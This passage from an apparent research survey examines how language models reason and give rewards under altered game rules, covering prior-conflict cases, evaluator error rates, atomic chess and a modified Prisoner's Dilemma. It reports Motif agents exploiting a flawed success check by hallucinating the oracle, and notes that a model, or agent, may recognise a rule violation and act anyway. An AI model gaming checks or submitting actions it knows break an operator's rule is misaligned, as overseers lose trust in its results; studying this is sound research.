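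Wu and colleagues require a comprehension check to be much simpler than the main task and to have different answers in the default and altered worlds. For addition in base 9, they ask the model for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because digits stop at 8, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. The prompt describes the rule in the same words as in the main task, so a correct answer shows that the model can understand the rule from that wording.

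Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to match each formal rule to one of five plain descriptions. Most models scored close to 100%, even for the exchanged operators, so most of the later mistakes probably didn't come from misreading the notation. But matching one rule to its description is much easier than applying dozens of rules in a row, so a high score on this check leaves other explanations for failure open. The shootout had no separate check, so its score can't distinguish a model that misread the rule about misses from one that understood it but counted goals out of habit.

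Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, so neither matches base 10 exactly. Their melody task has a similar problem, because a musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

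Albright and colleagues' trial with a second game is a clearer case. Players take turns opening doors, two of which hide goats. Models were right 98.9% of the time when the first player to find a goat won, and 93.3% when the last player to find one won. The altered rule goes against habit, but it also requires reading to the end, while under the usual rule a reader can stop at the first goat.

The choice of cases can also make one test harder than another. Albright and colleagues repeated the shootout with three solved examples in the prompt, taking both the examples and the new question from the half of the earlier matches that models had most often got wrong. Average accuracy over all seven versions fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. They suggest that the models weren't familiar with this way of prompting, but harder questions would lower the score even if the examples did no harm. Accuracy also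 fell by about 12 points in the ordinary game, so the cause isn't specific to altered rules.

### Why averages hide the effect

A model that ignores an altered rule still gets the right answer whenever both rules agree. Suppose they disagree in a share c of the cases. Overall accuracy is then

A = (1 − c) · A_agree + c · A_conflict

Suppose the altered rule changes the correct answer in 20% of cases (c = 20%). A model that gets 95% of the unchanged cases right but only 40% of the changed ones has an overall accuracy of 84%. This is only 11 points below its 95% accuracy in the default world, but its accuracy has fallen by 55 points in the changed cases, which are the only ones that test the rule.

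In the shootout, two teams that hit or miss at random tie in 252 of 1,024 possible matches, or about 25%, and the correct answer for a tie is the same under every rule. A model that always applied the usual rules would therefore still get about a quarter of matches right when misses score. It would average about 62% across all six altered versions, because three of them always have the same winner as the usual game.

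The remedy is to select prior-conflict cases, in which the best action under the altered rule differs from the best action under the default rule. Co and Konuganti do this with positions from a chess variant in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*. A program that knows both sets of rules should select the cases, because picking ones that models tend to fail would bias the results toward failure. Researchers should also report c, because when conflicts are rare, a score on selected cases overstates how much they affect ordinary play.

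### The plausible-but-wrong rate

The plausible-but-wrong rate is the share of prior-conflict cases in which the model prefers the action that would be best under the default rule. Unlike accuracy on those cases, it helps distinguish a model that keeps reverting to the default rule from a confused model that makes many kinds of mistakes.

The rate at which a model chooses the default-rule action means little without a baseline. Suppose two models face four options in each case, and both choose the default-rule action 25% of the time. The first picks at random, so it chooses every option equally often. The second gets the other 75% of cases right, so all of its errors are default-rule actions. Only the second shows any sign of a prior.

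For this reason it helps to look at the errors separately. In a constructed example, a model faces 100 prior-conflict cases with four options each:

| Choice | Cases | Expected if the errors were random |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under the altered rule | 58 | 58 |
| Best action under the default rule | 33 | 14 |
| Either of the other two actions | 9 | 28 |

The plausible-but-wrong rate is 33%. The model made 42 errors on items with three wrong options each, so random errors would put 14 of them on the default-rule action. The model chose that action in 33 of its errors, or 79%.

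With only 42 errors, that percentage is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range for a proportion p̂ observed in n cases:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 33/42, n = 42 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 64% to 88%. Random errors would give 33%, far below this range, which suggests reversion to the default rule rather than general confusion.

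The interval assumes that the cases are independent. If 20 of them came from one game in which the agent misread the map at the start, they'd be closer to one mistake than to 20. Giving every model the same set of saved situations, taken from many games, avoids most of this problem. It also prevents an agent's early mistakes from affecting which situations it faces later.

Models may also choose the default-rule action by mistake because it comes first in the list, has the longest description or involves the nearest object, so random choice isn't always the right baseline. Running the same cases with neutral names can reveal this, because the new names remove most of the prior but leave position and length unchanged. If 60% of the errors in the renamed version were also choices of that action, the prior would explain much less of the 79% than a comparison with the 33% expected from random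 choice suggests.

This measure also needs at least three options. With only two, every error is the default-rule action, so that action's share of errors is always 100%, whatever the cause. A shootout without a tie has two wrong answers, the usual winner and "both teams", so random errors would match the default rule 50% of the time. Comparing Gemma's errors with that baseline would have shown whether it was reverting to ordinary soccer or just counting badly.

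### Counting an evaluator's errors

The same count works for an evaluator, which scores actions instead of choosing one. For each prior-conflict case, the researcher asks it to score the best action under the altered rule and the best under the default rule. If the default-rule action scores higher, the case counts as plausible but wrong. When the evaluator scores all four options, the researcher can also see which scores highest and use the same baseline as for an agent.

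If a test compares only two actions, the baseline error rate has to come from the same pairs under the default rule. Suppose an evaluator prefers the wrong action in 10 of 100 pairs when the prompt states the default rule, and in 33 of the same pairs when it states the altered rule. If ordinary mistakes are equally common under both rules, about 23 of the 33 errors are due to the change. The order of the two actions can affect the verdict, so the researcher should present each pair in both orders. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) describes a procedure in which the model judges both orders and, if its verdicts conflict, reviews the two arguments before making a final decision.

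Results should list ties in a separate column, because a tie isn't a reversion but still doesn't help the policy choose between the actions. In that study, ChatGPT rated two answers separately from 0 to 9 and gave both the same score in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on the prompt and question set. One advantage of using option probabilities is that they rarely tie exactly.

For training, the size of the gap between the two scores matters as well as its direction. In the lava example, an evaluator that gives "good" a probability of 0.44 for stepping onto lava and one that gives it 0.05 both have a plausible-but-wrong rate of 100%, but only the second makes the agent take the detour.

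For a single choice, the evaluator changes what the agent learns to do if

β · [r_LM(default-rule action) − r_LM(altered-rule action)] > Q(altered-rule action) − Q(default-rule action)

Here Q is the return each action leads to under the task's own rewards, and the evaluator's later rewards are assumed to be equal for both actions. Suppose the better action is worth 0.24 more and the weight β is 1. If the evaluator wrongly prefers the worse action by 0.02, the agent still ends up choosing the better one, but if it does so by 0.6, the agent ends up choosing the worse one. Two evaluators that each get 33 pairs out of 100 wrong can therefore produce very different agents if their errors differ in size.

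The gap has to be measured on the numbers the policy receives. Zheng and colleagues' classifier uses a threshold of 0.5, so probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 for two actions end up as far apart as 0.01 and 0.99. A slight lean towards the familiar rule therefore becomes the largest possible error in the reward.

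## Language models as evaluators when the dynamics are unfamiliar

Measuring how often an evaluator rewards the plausible but wrong action would require showing it prior-conflict cases from an altered world and counting its errors. Four studies from 2023 and 2024 examined rewards of this kind, but none made that count. Klissarov and colleagues compared a language model's preferences with the true value of game positions, in ordinary games and in one altered game. Pignatelli and colleagues checked whether models recognize a completed step. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, measured how much an agent slows down when it gets credit too easily. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents on a model's preferences and then looked at what the agents had learned to do. The error rates in these studies are historical because newer models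 have replaced the ones tested, but how a wrong judgement reaches the policy depends much less on the model's age.

### Wordle with different colours

In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks a letter green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere and black if the word doesn't contain it. Klissarov and colleagues changed this colour code to make a new game, Eldrow, in which a language model acts as an evaluator under the altered rules.

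The evaluator compared descriptions of games in progress. The researchers fitted a reward model to its pairwise preferences and compared the output with the optimal value function, which gives the return a near-perfect player can expect from each position. In ordinary Wordle, the correlation was almost perfect. In Eldrow, it was very poor, and the researchers' chart shows it on an axis from −0.4 to 0.2 instead of 0 to 1. When they added hints about the new rules to the prompt, the correlation returned to its level in ordinary Wordle.

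A poor correlation with the true values doesn't show whether the evaluator is still using the usual colour code. If the new code swaps green and black, five black letters win the game, but an evaluator using the usual code ranks them last, so its correlation is negative. If the new code swaps yellow and black instead, five green letters still win, and the same mistake leaves part of the ranking intact. An evaluator that picks at random has a correlation near zero under either swap. These cases can be distinguished only with prior-conflict pairs, which the usual and new codes rank differently.

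The wording of the prompt matters here too. Klissarov and colleagues' standard Wordle prompt spells out the usual meaning of each colour. If they kept that text for the first Eldrow test, the evaluator's mistakes may come from the prompt rather than its prior, as with GPT-3 and the waterproofed robot. The recovery is easier to interpret. The evaluator's preferences tracked progress again once it had information about the new code, so its earlier failure wasn't a general inability to judge the altered game.

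Klissarov and colleagues also measured the model's perplexity, which shows how poorly it predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if five tokens were equally likely. The description of Wordle's rules scored 5.06 and that of Eldrow's scored 6.97. The researchers considered this gap small, so they tried hints in the prompt before more demanding methods. The quality of the rewards collapsed even though the perplexities differed only modestly, so perplexity would have been a poor predictor of the collapse.

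### Useful rewards from a poor predictor

Klissarov and colleagues' main experiments cover four domains with ordinary rules, but in some tasks the language model can predict little about what an action will do. MiniWob-Hard consists of five difficult web tasks, such as ticking the right boxes or playing tic-tac-toe. Wordle tests reasoning and planning, and NetHack tests exploration over very long games. In MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a ball into a goal or sweeps an object into a hole, and the model receives only images.

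In each domain they compared a language model that acts with one that evaluates. The agent, GPT-4o, chose every action. Its prompt included solved examples and instructions to reason step by step and to criticize and revise its plans. The evaluators, which were smaller models (Llama 3 for text and Google's PaliGemma for images), compared pairs of observations. A separate policy learned only from the resulting reward, with none from the task itself. These policies did well in all four domains, averaged over 10 runs. GPT-4o matched them on the web pages but did poorly in the other three domains.

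Part of this gap comes from practice, because the separate policy learned over many steps while GPT-4o learned nothing between games. In a further comparison, the researchers trained the acting model too. After a million steps, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded 9% of the time, while a policy trained on an evaluator's preferences succeeded 72% of the time. An acting model that imitated expert play reached 87%, but it needed a large set of expert examples and about 350 times as much computation. Klissarov and colleagues also tried adding the evaluator's reward to GPT-4o's prompt as text, but this made no significant difference, so the evaluator's judgements were apparently of little use to a model that couldn't practise.

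Klissarov and colleagues tested what language models know about the dynamics to find out why GPT-4o acted so badly. In one version, the model saw the current observation and an action, and had to pick the true next observation over a random one. In the other, it saw two successive observations and had to pick the action that connected them over a random action. Guessing gives 50% on both, and the models did relatively poorly. They did worse still when they had to write out the next observation instead of choosing it, getting 65% right on the web pages, 28% in Wordle and none in NetHack. The researchers suggest that this weakness may explain the poor direct play, although their Wordle results are evidence of other causes as well.

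Choosing between a true and a random observation is an easy test, since the random one will often look out of place. The same design could measure how strongly a model's prior expectations influence its choices in an altered world if the wrong option were what the default rule would produce. For instance, after a player hits a diamond-bearing stone with bare hands, the model would choose between an inventory with a new diamond and an unchanged inventory.

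A model with such a weak grasp of what actions do can still give useful rewards, because an evaluator that compares situations doesn't have to know how to get from one to another. The policy's return depends on the reward for each situation and on the dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), and the game supplies the dynamics every time the agent moves. Suppose a corridor has an exit at the right-hand end, and the controller's "right" button moves the agent left and its "left" button moves the agent right. A language model asked to predict the result of pressing "right" would be wrong every time. As an evaluator, it would still give higher rewards to positions closer to the exit, and the policy would soon learn to press "left".

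This division of labour fails when the altered rule changes which situations lead to the goal. In the altered Crafter world where a table requires diamonds, an evaluator might wrongly rate a player carrying wood as closer to a table than one carrying diamonds, and practice with the controls would not correct that error. An evaluator that scores actions instead of situations would fail even in the corridor, where it would favour the "right" button. The same evaluator could therefore pass a test with swapped controls and fail one with a new recipe, so success in one would be no reason to trust it in the other.

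Klissarov and colleagues show how much an evaluator's expectations can help when they are correct. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the fitted reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. The agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps it needed with only the game's own reward, given at the goal.

An evaluator's judgements can also go out of date as the policy improves. In one NetHack experiment, the researchers asked for preferences that would encourage exploration. Performance collapsed when they collected all the preferences before training began, probably because the policy kept changing and reaching situations that the early data didn't cover. It also collapsed when the reward depended only on the current observation. Both problems would be worse in an altered world, because the initial judgements would leave out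 what the agent discovers there.

### Teaching the evaluator about the task

Hints in the prompt were enough for Eldrow, but they can't help an evaluator that doesn't recognize the images it is given. Policies trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time in the MetaWorld task of sweeping an object into a hole. The model's perplexity on written descriptions of the images was 16.03, far higher than for the rules of either word game.

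Klissarov and colleagues therefore fine-tuned PaliGemma to produce captions that GPT-4o had written for images from the task. A few passes through about 100 image-caption pairs were enough to greatly improve the policies that learned from PaliGemma's preferences. The model's scores on four general tests of visual reasoning fell only slightly, except on AI2D, where they rose.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to act by imitating expert demonstrations of the task. Whenever its performance improved substantially, the model lost previous knowledge, and its general scores dropped sharply after thousands of passes through the data. Training it to act could still be the better choice for someone who cares only about this one task, because it can produce a more successful policy.

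The paper describes fine-tuning as a remedy for unfamiliar dynamics, but the captions taught PaliGemma to recognize scenes, not to expect different consequences. A model could learn to caption an image perfectly as "the robot is standing on lava" and still judge the situation to be bad in a world where lava is harmless. Captions for an altered world would have to include what happened next, and the experiment doesn't show how many such captions a model would need to overcome a firm expectation.

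Knowledge of the task matters when language models write rewards as programs. GPT-4o's reward programs for MetaWorld led to 5% success without background information about how the environment worked and 76% with it. The same information raised Llama 3's success only from 0% to 10%, so having the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can turn them into a good reward. Policies trained on PaliGemma's preferences, rather than on a reward program, reached 72%.

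### Mistaking ordinary steps for progress

Pignatelli and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether language models can tell when a step completes a subgoal, using the two-room game in which an agent needs a key to unlock a door. They collected 256 single steps from random play, chosen so that picking up the key, unlocking the door and achieving nothing were about equally common. A person labelled each step, and seven openly available language models then judged the same steps. The prompt named the two subgoals in half the tests and asked the model to work out its own in the other half. The models saw either the full game screen or only the nine-by-nine area around the agent.

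| Model | Named subgoals, full screen | Named subgoals, nearby area | Own subgoals, full screen | Own subgoals, nearby area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 58% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 70% | 69% | 66% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 61% | 70% | 39% |
| Command R | 57% | 69% | 52% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 33% | 68% | 33% | 52% |

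Pignatelli and colleagues compare these accuracies with 33% for random answers and conclude that most of the models can recognize a completed subgoal. That baseline is easy to beat. The person found a completed subgoal in 171 of the 256 steps, so on a simple yes-or-no count, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 67% of the time, and few of the models did clearly better.

When training an agent, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. With the subgoals named and the full screen visible, Llama 3 70B missed half of the real achievements (86 of 171) but wrongly reported one in only 3 of the 85 steps without one. When it chose its own subgoals, it missed only 6 achievements but wrongly reported one in 66 of those 85 steps. Its overall accuracy rose from 65% to 72%, but the share of steps without an achievement that would earn a false reward rose from about 4% to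 78%.

Some of those 66 errors may reflect a different but reasonable definition of a subgoal. Models often counted going to an object as a subgoal, while the person's list contained only the key and the door. Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the comparison unfair. But an agent would still receive a bonus for each of those steps, and here the bonuses depend on the model's expectations about the game.

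Selecting the steps evenly also understates how common false rewards would be in real play, where very few steps achieve anything. Suppose that 100 steps in 10,000 complete a subgoal and that Llama 3 70B makes errors at the same rates as in the test. With named subgoals, it would reward about 50 real achievements and 350 steps that achieved nothing, so only one reward in eight would be correct. With its own subgoals, it would reward about 96 real achievements and nearly 7,700 other steps. Since every bonus is worth as much as reaching the final goal, an agent could earn a high total reward without going near the door.

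Pignatelli and colleagues did not train an agent. They also used the game's ordinary rules, so their error rates are for an evaluator whose expectations are correct. Altered rules would add further errors. The researchers note that the model relies entirely on prior knowledge and learns nothing while it assigns rewards, which they see as a limit on its accuracy over time.

### How partial credit slows an agent down

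Huang and colleagues trained agents with extra rewards based on language and found that these rewards can do more harm than good. They tested the agents in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must climb ladders, jump over skulls and collect a key before receiving any reward. They took written instructions for three of its rooms from game forums. A reward model compared the agent's recent play with the current instruction and gave a reward when the two matched.

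Unlike a prompted evaluator, this reward model combined a language encoder with a visual one and a classifier, which the researchers trained on 5,000 labelled clips of the game. They also wrote simulated versions that compared the agent's moves with a list of correct ones, to separate the effect of the reward rule from mistakes in reading the screen. All the agents in the table also received a bonus for reaching new situations. The learning score is the number of wins during training divided by the number of episodes, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

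| Added language reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated, exact matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained reward model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

The agents did badly whenever the reward model gave credit for partial matches. The instruction "cut down the tree" includes both an action and an object, so a player who walks up to the tree and swings at nothing satisfies part of it. A classifier with a smooth output will usually give such a player some reward. It may also fail to capture the order of events, since it reduces a whole sequence of play to a single number. In one room, agents that could collect rewards out of order kept following the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door, even though it was locked and they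 didn't have the key.

Huang and colleagues show with a formula why this slows learning. In simplified form, suppose a policy follows a route to the goal with probability P and otherwise follows a route that only partly matches the instructions. Its expected return is

G_partial + P · (G_goal − G_partial)

where G_partial and G_goal are the returns from the two routes. Training raises P because doing so raises the return, and the strength of that push depends on the difference in the brackets. If the goal route returns 3 and the other returns 0, raising P by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the expected return. If partial credit lifts the other route to 2, the same change adds only 0.1. The goal route is still the best one, but the agent has much less reason to move towards it.

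A guarantee that the best policy stays the same is therefore of limited help. Huang and colleagues used potential-based rewards, which in theory provide that guarantee, but the agents still slowed down or failed within the 20 million frames available for training.

Even exact rewards gave no statistically significant gain over the bonus for new situations. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described only one way through a room. An agent without the instructions found a shortcut by jumping off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with language rewards did learn faster, so the harm depends on the task. The researchers also expect less harm when there are fewer actions to choose from, and think such rewards could be useful where exploration is dangerous.

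None of these failures required an altered rule, since the forum instructions were correct. But in an altered world, a plausible but wrong action often looks like a partial match. If wood comes from grass and a player walks to a tree to get it, a lenient evaluator would give some credit for seeking the right object. If Huang and colleagues' mechanism carries over, that credit would impair the policy's learning even when the evaluator scores the correct action higher, because learning depends on the size of the gap between the two scores.

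### A good reward with an unwanted result

*Motif* shows that a language model's preferences can help an agent a great deal and still lead to unexpected behavior. The study trained a reward model on Llama 2's preferences between pairs of NetHack's text messages. Agents that learned only from this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed more monsters and survived longer, which is closer to how people play.

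The researchers then combined the reward with NetHack's own reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agents succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where earlier systems had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. They then stood beside another monster, without attacking it, until they hallucinated that it was the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the oracle.

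Agents trained on either reward alone didn't do this. The language model's preferences made the agent skilled enough to survive for thousands of turns, and the flaw in the game's check let it use those skills to earn reward. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the resulting agents went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. So an evaluator's individual judgements can all be sensible and still not predict how a policy trained on them will behave. A low plausible-but-wrong rate would be a good sign in an altered world, but someone would still have to watch the trained agent play. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 system, which collects its labels during training, is a later development of this approach.

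### Limiting the damage from wrong advice

One remedy is to reduce the evaluator's influence as training goes on. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023), in *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, asked GPT-4 to rate every available action from 0 to 1. They added the rating to the task's own reward with a weight that fell steadily over time, because they expected GPT-4 to be wrong now and then and wanted the task's reward to take precedence. To save computation, they stored each rating in a dictionary and reused it whenever the same situation came up. A mistaken rating therefore stays in use for the rest of the run, and only the falling weight reduces its effect.

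The harmless lava from the earlier constructed example shows how long this can take. The agent preferred the detour as long as the penalty for each lava cell was above about 0.123. If the weight on the evaluator's penalty falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, a penalty that starts at 0.3 drops below that level after 59% of the schedule, and one that starts at 0.9 does so after 86%. From then on, the route through the lava is better, but the agent still has to discover this by trying it.

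When the prior is right, reducing the weight to zero removes good advice. An agent that hasn't reached the goal by then has only the task reward to learn from, and it has never received that reward. A slower decline keeps good advice available for longer but leaves less time to recover from bad advice, and the researcher has to choose the schedule without knowing which problem the agent will face. Triantafyllidis and colleagues report better performance than related exploration methods, but their robot task follows ordinary logic, in which a drawer has to be open before anyone can take something out of it, so it tests the method where the advice is mostly sound.

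*Motif* limits repetition instead. It divides the reward for a message by a power of the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. Klissarov and colleagues give the exponent as 3, so the reward falls to one-eighth of its original value on the second appearance and one twenty-seventh on the third. However often the message appears, the total can't exceed about 1.2 times the first reward. In the earlier example, this would cut the value of walking back and forth on rewarded floor forever from 20c to at most about 1.2c.

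The limit would help less with the lava. With a first penalty of 0.3 and a second of 0.0375, the short route's return is 0.567, still below the detour's 0.663. The limit also reduces the reward for actions worth repeating. An agent that should kill every monster it meets earns only a thousandth of the original reward the tenth time the same message appears.

A third approach is to keep the advice until the game's rewards contradict it. A reward machine makes this check precise by listing the stages of a task, the events that lead from each stage to the next, and the reward that follows. For example, an evaluator might advise that the agent must pick up a key, then open a door, and then reach the goal for a reward of 1. The learning program records the events and rewards in each episode. If the agent opens the door without a key and still receives the reward, the advice is wrong and the program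 discards it.

This method can remove wrong advice without making correct advice expire on a schedule, but it depends on the agent doing something the advice discourages. If the door in an altered world needs no key, an agent that fetches one anyway will still open the door and receive its reward, so the episode is consistent with the advice. Only an agent that opens the door without the key contradicts the advice, and an added reward for picking up the key makes that less likely. If the agent skips the key and reaches the goal in one episode out of 1,000, it will take 1,000 episodes on average before the program can drop the advice.

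A program may also discard correct advice if the game involves chance. Suppose the final reward fails to appear in 5% of successful episodes. A program that discards advice after a single contradiction then has a 64% chance of discarding correct advice within 20 successful episodes. Requiring several contradictions makes that mistake rarer, but the program also keeps wrong advice for longer.

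## Agents that are told the altered rule

An agent whose prompt states the altered rule does not need to discover it. If the agent still chooses the move that the usual rules favour, it has misread the rule, drawn a wrong conclusion from it, or drawn the right conclusion but not acted on it.

Tang and colleagues supplied the rules in one condition of their survival game, but board games allow more exact measurement because a program can put a value on every move. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used chess for a simpler test. They swapped the bishops and knights in the starting position and asked models to judge whether four-move openings were legal, without choosing any moves themselves. Half of the 400 openings were legal only with the normal setup and half only with the swapped one, so a model that ignored the swap would get every answer wrong, while one that guessed would get about half right.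 For the comprehension check, they asked where each of the four knights and four bishops starts.

### Atomic chess

Atomic chess has the same board, pieces, starting position and notation as ordinary chess, but each capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and every piece except pawns on the surrounding squares. A player who blows up the opposing king wins immediately. Players may not blow up their own king, so a king can never capture.

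*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In every position, the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess, so all 200 are prior-conflict cases. Co and Konuganti describe what appears to be the same benchmark in three other workshop papers, with the same two models and the same range of results, so the four papers count as one piece of evidence.

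A constructed chess position shows how much the two sets of rules can differ. White has a king on g1, a queen on d3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The letters stand for columns and the numbers for rows. It is White's turn.

| White's move | Ordinary chess | Atomic chess |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes queen on d8 | White wins by checkmate | Black wins on the next move |
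| Queen takes pawn on h7 | White loses the queen for a pawn | White wins immediately |

In ordinary chess, taking the queen on d8 is checkmate along the back row, because Black's king is trapped behind its own pawns and no Black piece can block the check or take the white queen. In atomic chess, the same capture destroys both queens, but Black's king survives because it is two squares outside the explosion. Black's rook then moves along the second row and takes the pawn on f2, next to White's king, and the explosion ends the game. White should instead use the queen to take the pawn on h7. In ordinary chess the king would take the queen back, but in atomic chess the explosion reaches g8 and destroys the king.

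Co and Konuganti had the models play each position under both sets of rules and scored the moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning:

loss = Win%(best move) − Win%(chosen move)

In the constructed position, taking the queen loses nothing under ordinary rules and 100 percentage points under atomic rules. Across the 200 real positions, the models' average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under ordinary rules, even though the prompt stated the atomic rule word for word.

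Using the same positions for both conditions matters because language models also make mistakes in ordinary chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) reports that many leading models struggled to complete games or win consistently against a weak opponent.

However, a model could raise its ratio just by getting better at ordinary chess, without playing atomic chess any worse. A model that loses 23 points per move under atomic rules has a ratio of 2.3 if it loses 10 points per move under ordinary rules, but 4.6 if it loses only 5. The difference between the two losses, here 13 or 18 points, is a useful second figure.

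The selection of positions could also raise the atomic loss even for a player with no prior. Every position contains at least one severe blunder under atomic rules but may contain none under ordinary rules, so random moves might lose more in atomic chess. Scoring random legal moves under both sets of rules would show how much of the ratio comes from the selection.

When Co and Konuganti used positions that they hadn't filtered for conflict, the effect was hidden. That counts against the idea that these models find atomic chess harder in general, although unfiltered positions may also offer fewer chances to make serious mistakes. When they removed the rule from the prompt, performance collapsed, so the models were clearly making some use of the written rule, even though they may have seen atomic chess in training.

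### Refuting a move and playing it anyway

The average loss doesn't show how a model arrived at a bad move, so Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning. They found a recurring pattern they call unpropagated refutation, in which the model correctly works out that a move fails under atomic rules, then plays it.

In the constructed position, a model might correctly write that taking the queen would destroy both queens, that Black would then take on f2, and that White's king would explode. That gives White an excellent reason to look for another move. The refutation would be unpropagated if the model still took the queen.

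This mistake differs from misunderstanding the rule. To choose a good move, a model has to apply the rule to each candidate, judge the resulting position, and use that judgement to compare the candidates. In an unpropagated refutation, the model judges the position, but the judgement has no effect on the comparison. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti identify this as the main way the models failed to put the parts of the task together. They point out that an agent could break an operator's safety rule in the same way, by recognizing that an action violates the rule and then submitting it through a tool call.

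They take the pattern as evidence of "policy-level memorization", meaning that the model has learned a habit of choosing certain moves in certain positions, whether or not it can recite any particular game. A strong habit would explain why the model plays the familiar move even after refuting it. But the pattern also fits other explanations. A model might reject a move, find problems with several alternatives and return to the first. It might also lose track of an early conclusion during a long piece of reasoning. Either could happen in a difficult position under the ordinary rules.

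Counting how often models play a move they have just refuted would help to separate these explanations. If habit is the cause, they should do this more often when the move is the best one in ordinary chess than when it is some other tempting move. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how the model reached its choice, so a refutation that appears there may have had no effect on the decision.

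In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti report that using more computation for reasoning lowered the average loss under atomic rules, but not to the level for ordinary rules. This is what one would expect if some errors come from looking too few moves ahead and others from failing to use what the model has already found. Extra reasoning gives a model more time to discover that Black can take on f2, but the model may still play the same move after discovering this.

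### New payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Chess positions require long calculations, which may cause some of the errors. Georgousis and colleagues used games so small that a player can work out the best reply from four numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and the prompt lists the points for each combination. The altered game changes those points to the pattern of another well-known game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

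| Your move | Usual game, other cooperates | Usual game, other defects | Altered game, other cooperates | Altered game, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The only change is that the 4 and the 6 have traded places. In a single round of the usual game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, because 6 beats 4 and 2 beats 1. In the altered game, the best reply depends on the other player. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected points are

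cooperate: 6q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 5q

defect: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 5q is greater than 2 + 2q, so when q, the other player's chance of cooperating, is above one-third. A player who knows nothing about the other and assumes a 50% chance should cooperate, for an expected 3.5 points instead of 3. Georgousis and colleagues call mutual defection the "risk-dominant" outcome of the Stag Hunt, the one that uncertain players should prefer. That is true of many Stag Hunts, but not of one with these payoffs.

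Each game lasted 16 rounds. Two players who cooperate in every round each earn 64 points in the usual game and 96 in the altered one. If both defect in every round, each earns 32 in either game. Georgousis and colleagues also tried a version that kept the usual payoffs but renamed the actions S and H, for stag and hare, and one that changed both the names and the payoffs. They repeated each pairing five times.

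The table gives each model's average score against a copy of itself. Each player had a basic prompt, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, or a prompt asking for several points of view, and each figure averages the nine pairings of these prompts.

| Model | Usual game | New names | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64 | 63 | 96 | 96 |
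| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 64 | 62 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 37 | 35 | 72 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |

The second and fourth columns of scores correct an apparent swap of two tables in the first version of the paper. The table for new names alone shows players who always cooperate earning 96 points, but those payoffs allow them only 64. The table for both changes shows 64 where 96 would be right.

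The strongest models cooperated in every round of the usual game, and they would have scored 96 in the altered game by making exactly the same moves. Their scores of 96 therefore don't show that they noticed the change, although Georgousis and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign that the models responded to the new incentives.

Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 provide a better test, because they mostly defected in the usual game and had to change their behaviour to do well in the altered one. With thinking turned on, Sonnet 4 went from 15% of the possible gain over mutual defection in the usual game to 62% in the altered one. Without thinking, it went from 31% to 39%. Extra reasoning seems to have helped Sonnet 4 adapt, but it does not guarantee adaptation, since DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length before answering and only went from 6% to 15%. The scores varied a great deal between repetitions,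 so small differences in the table mean little.

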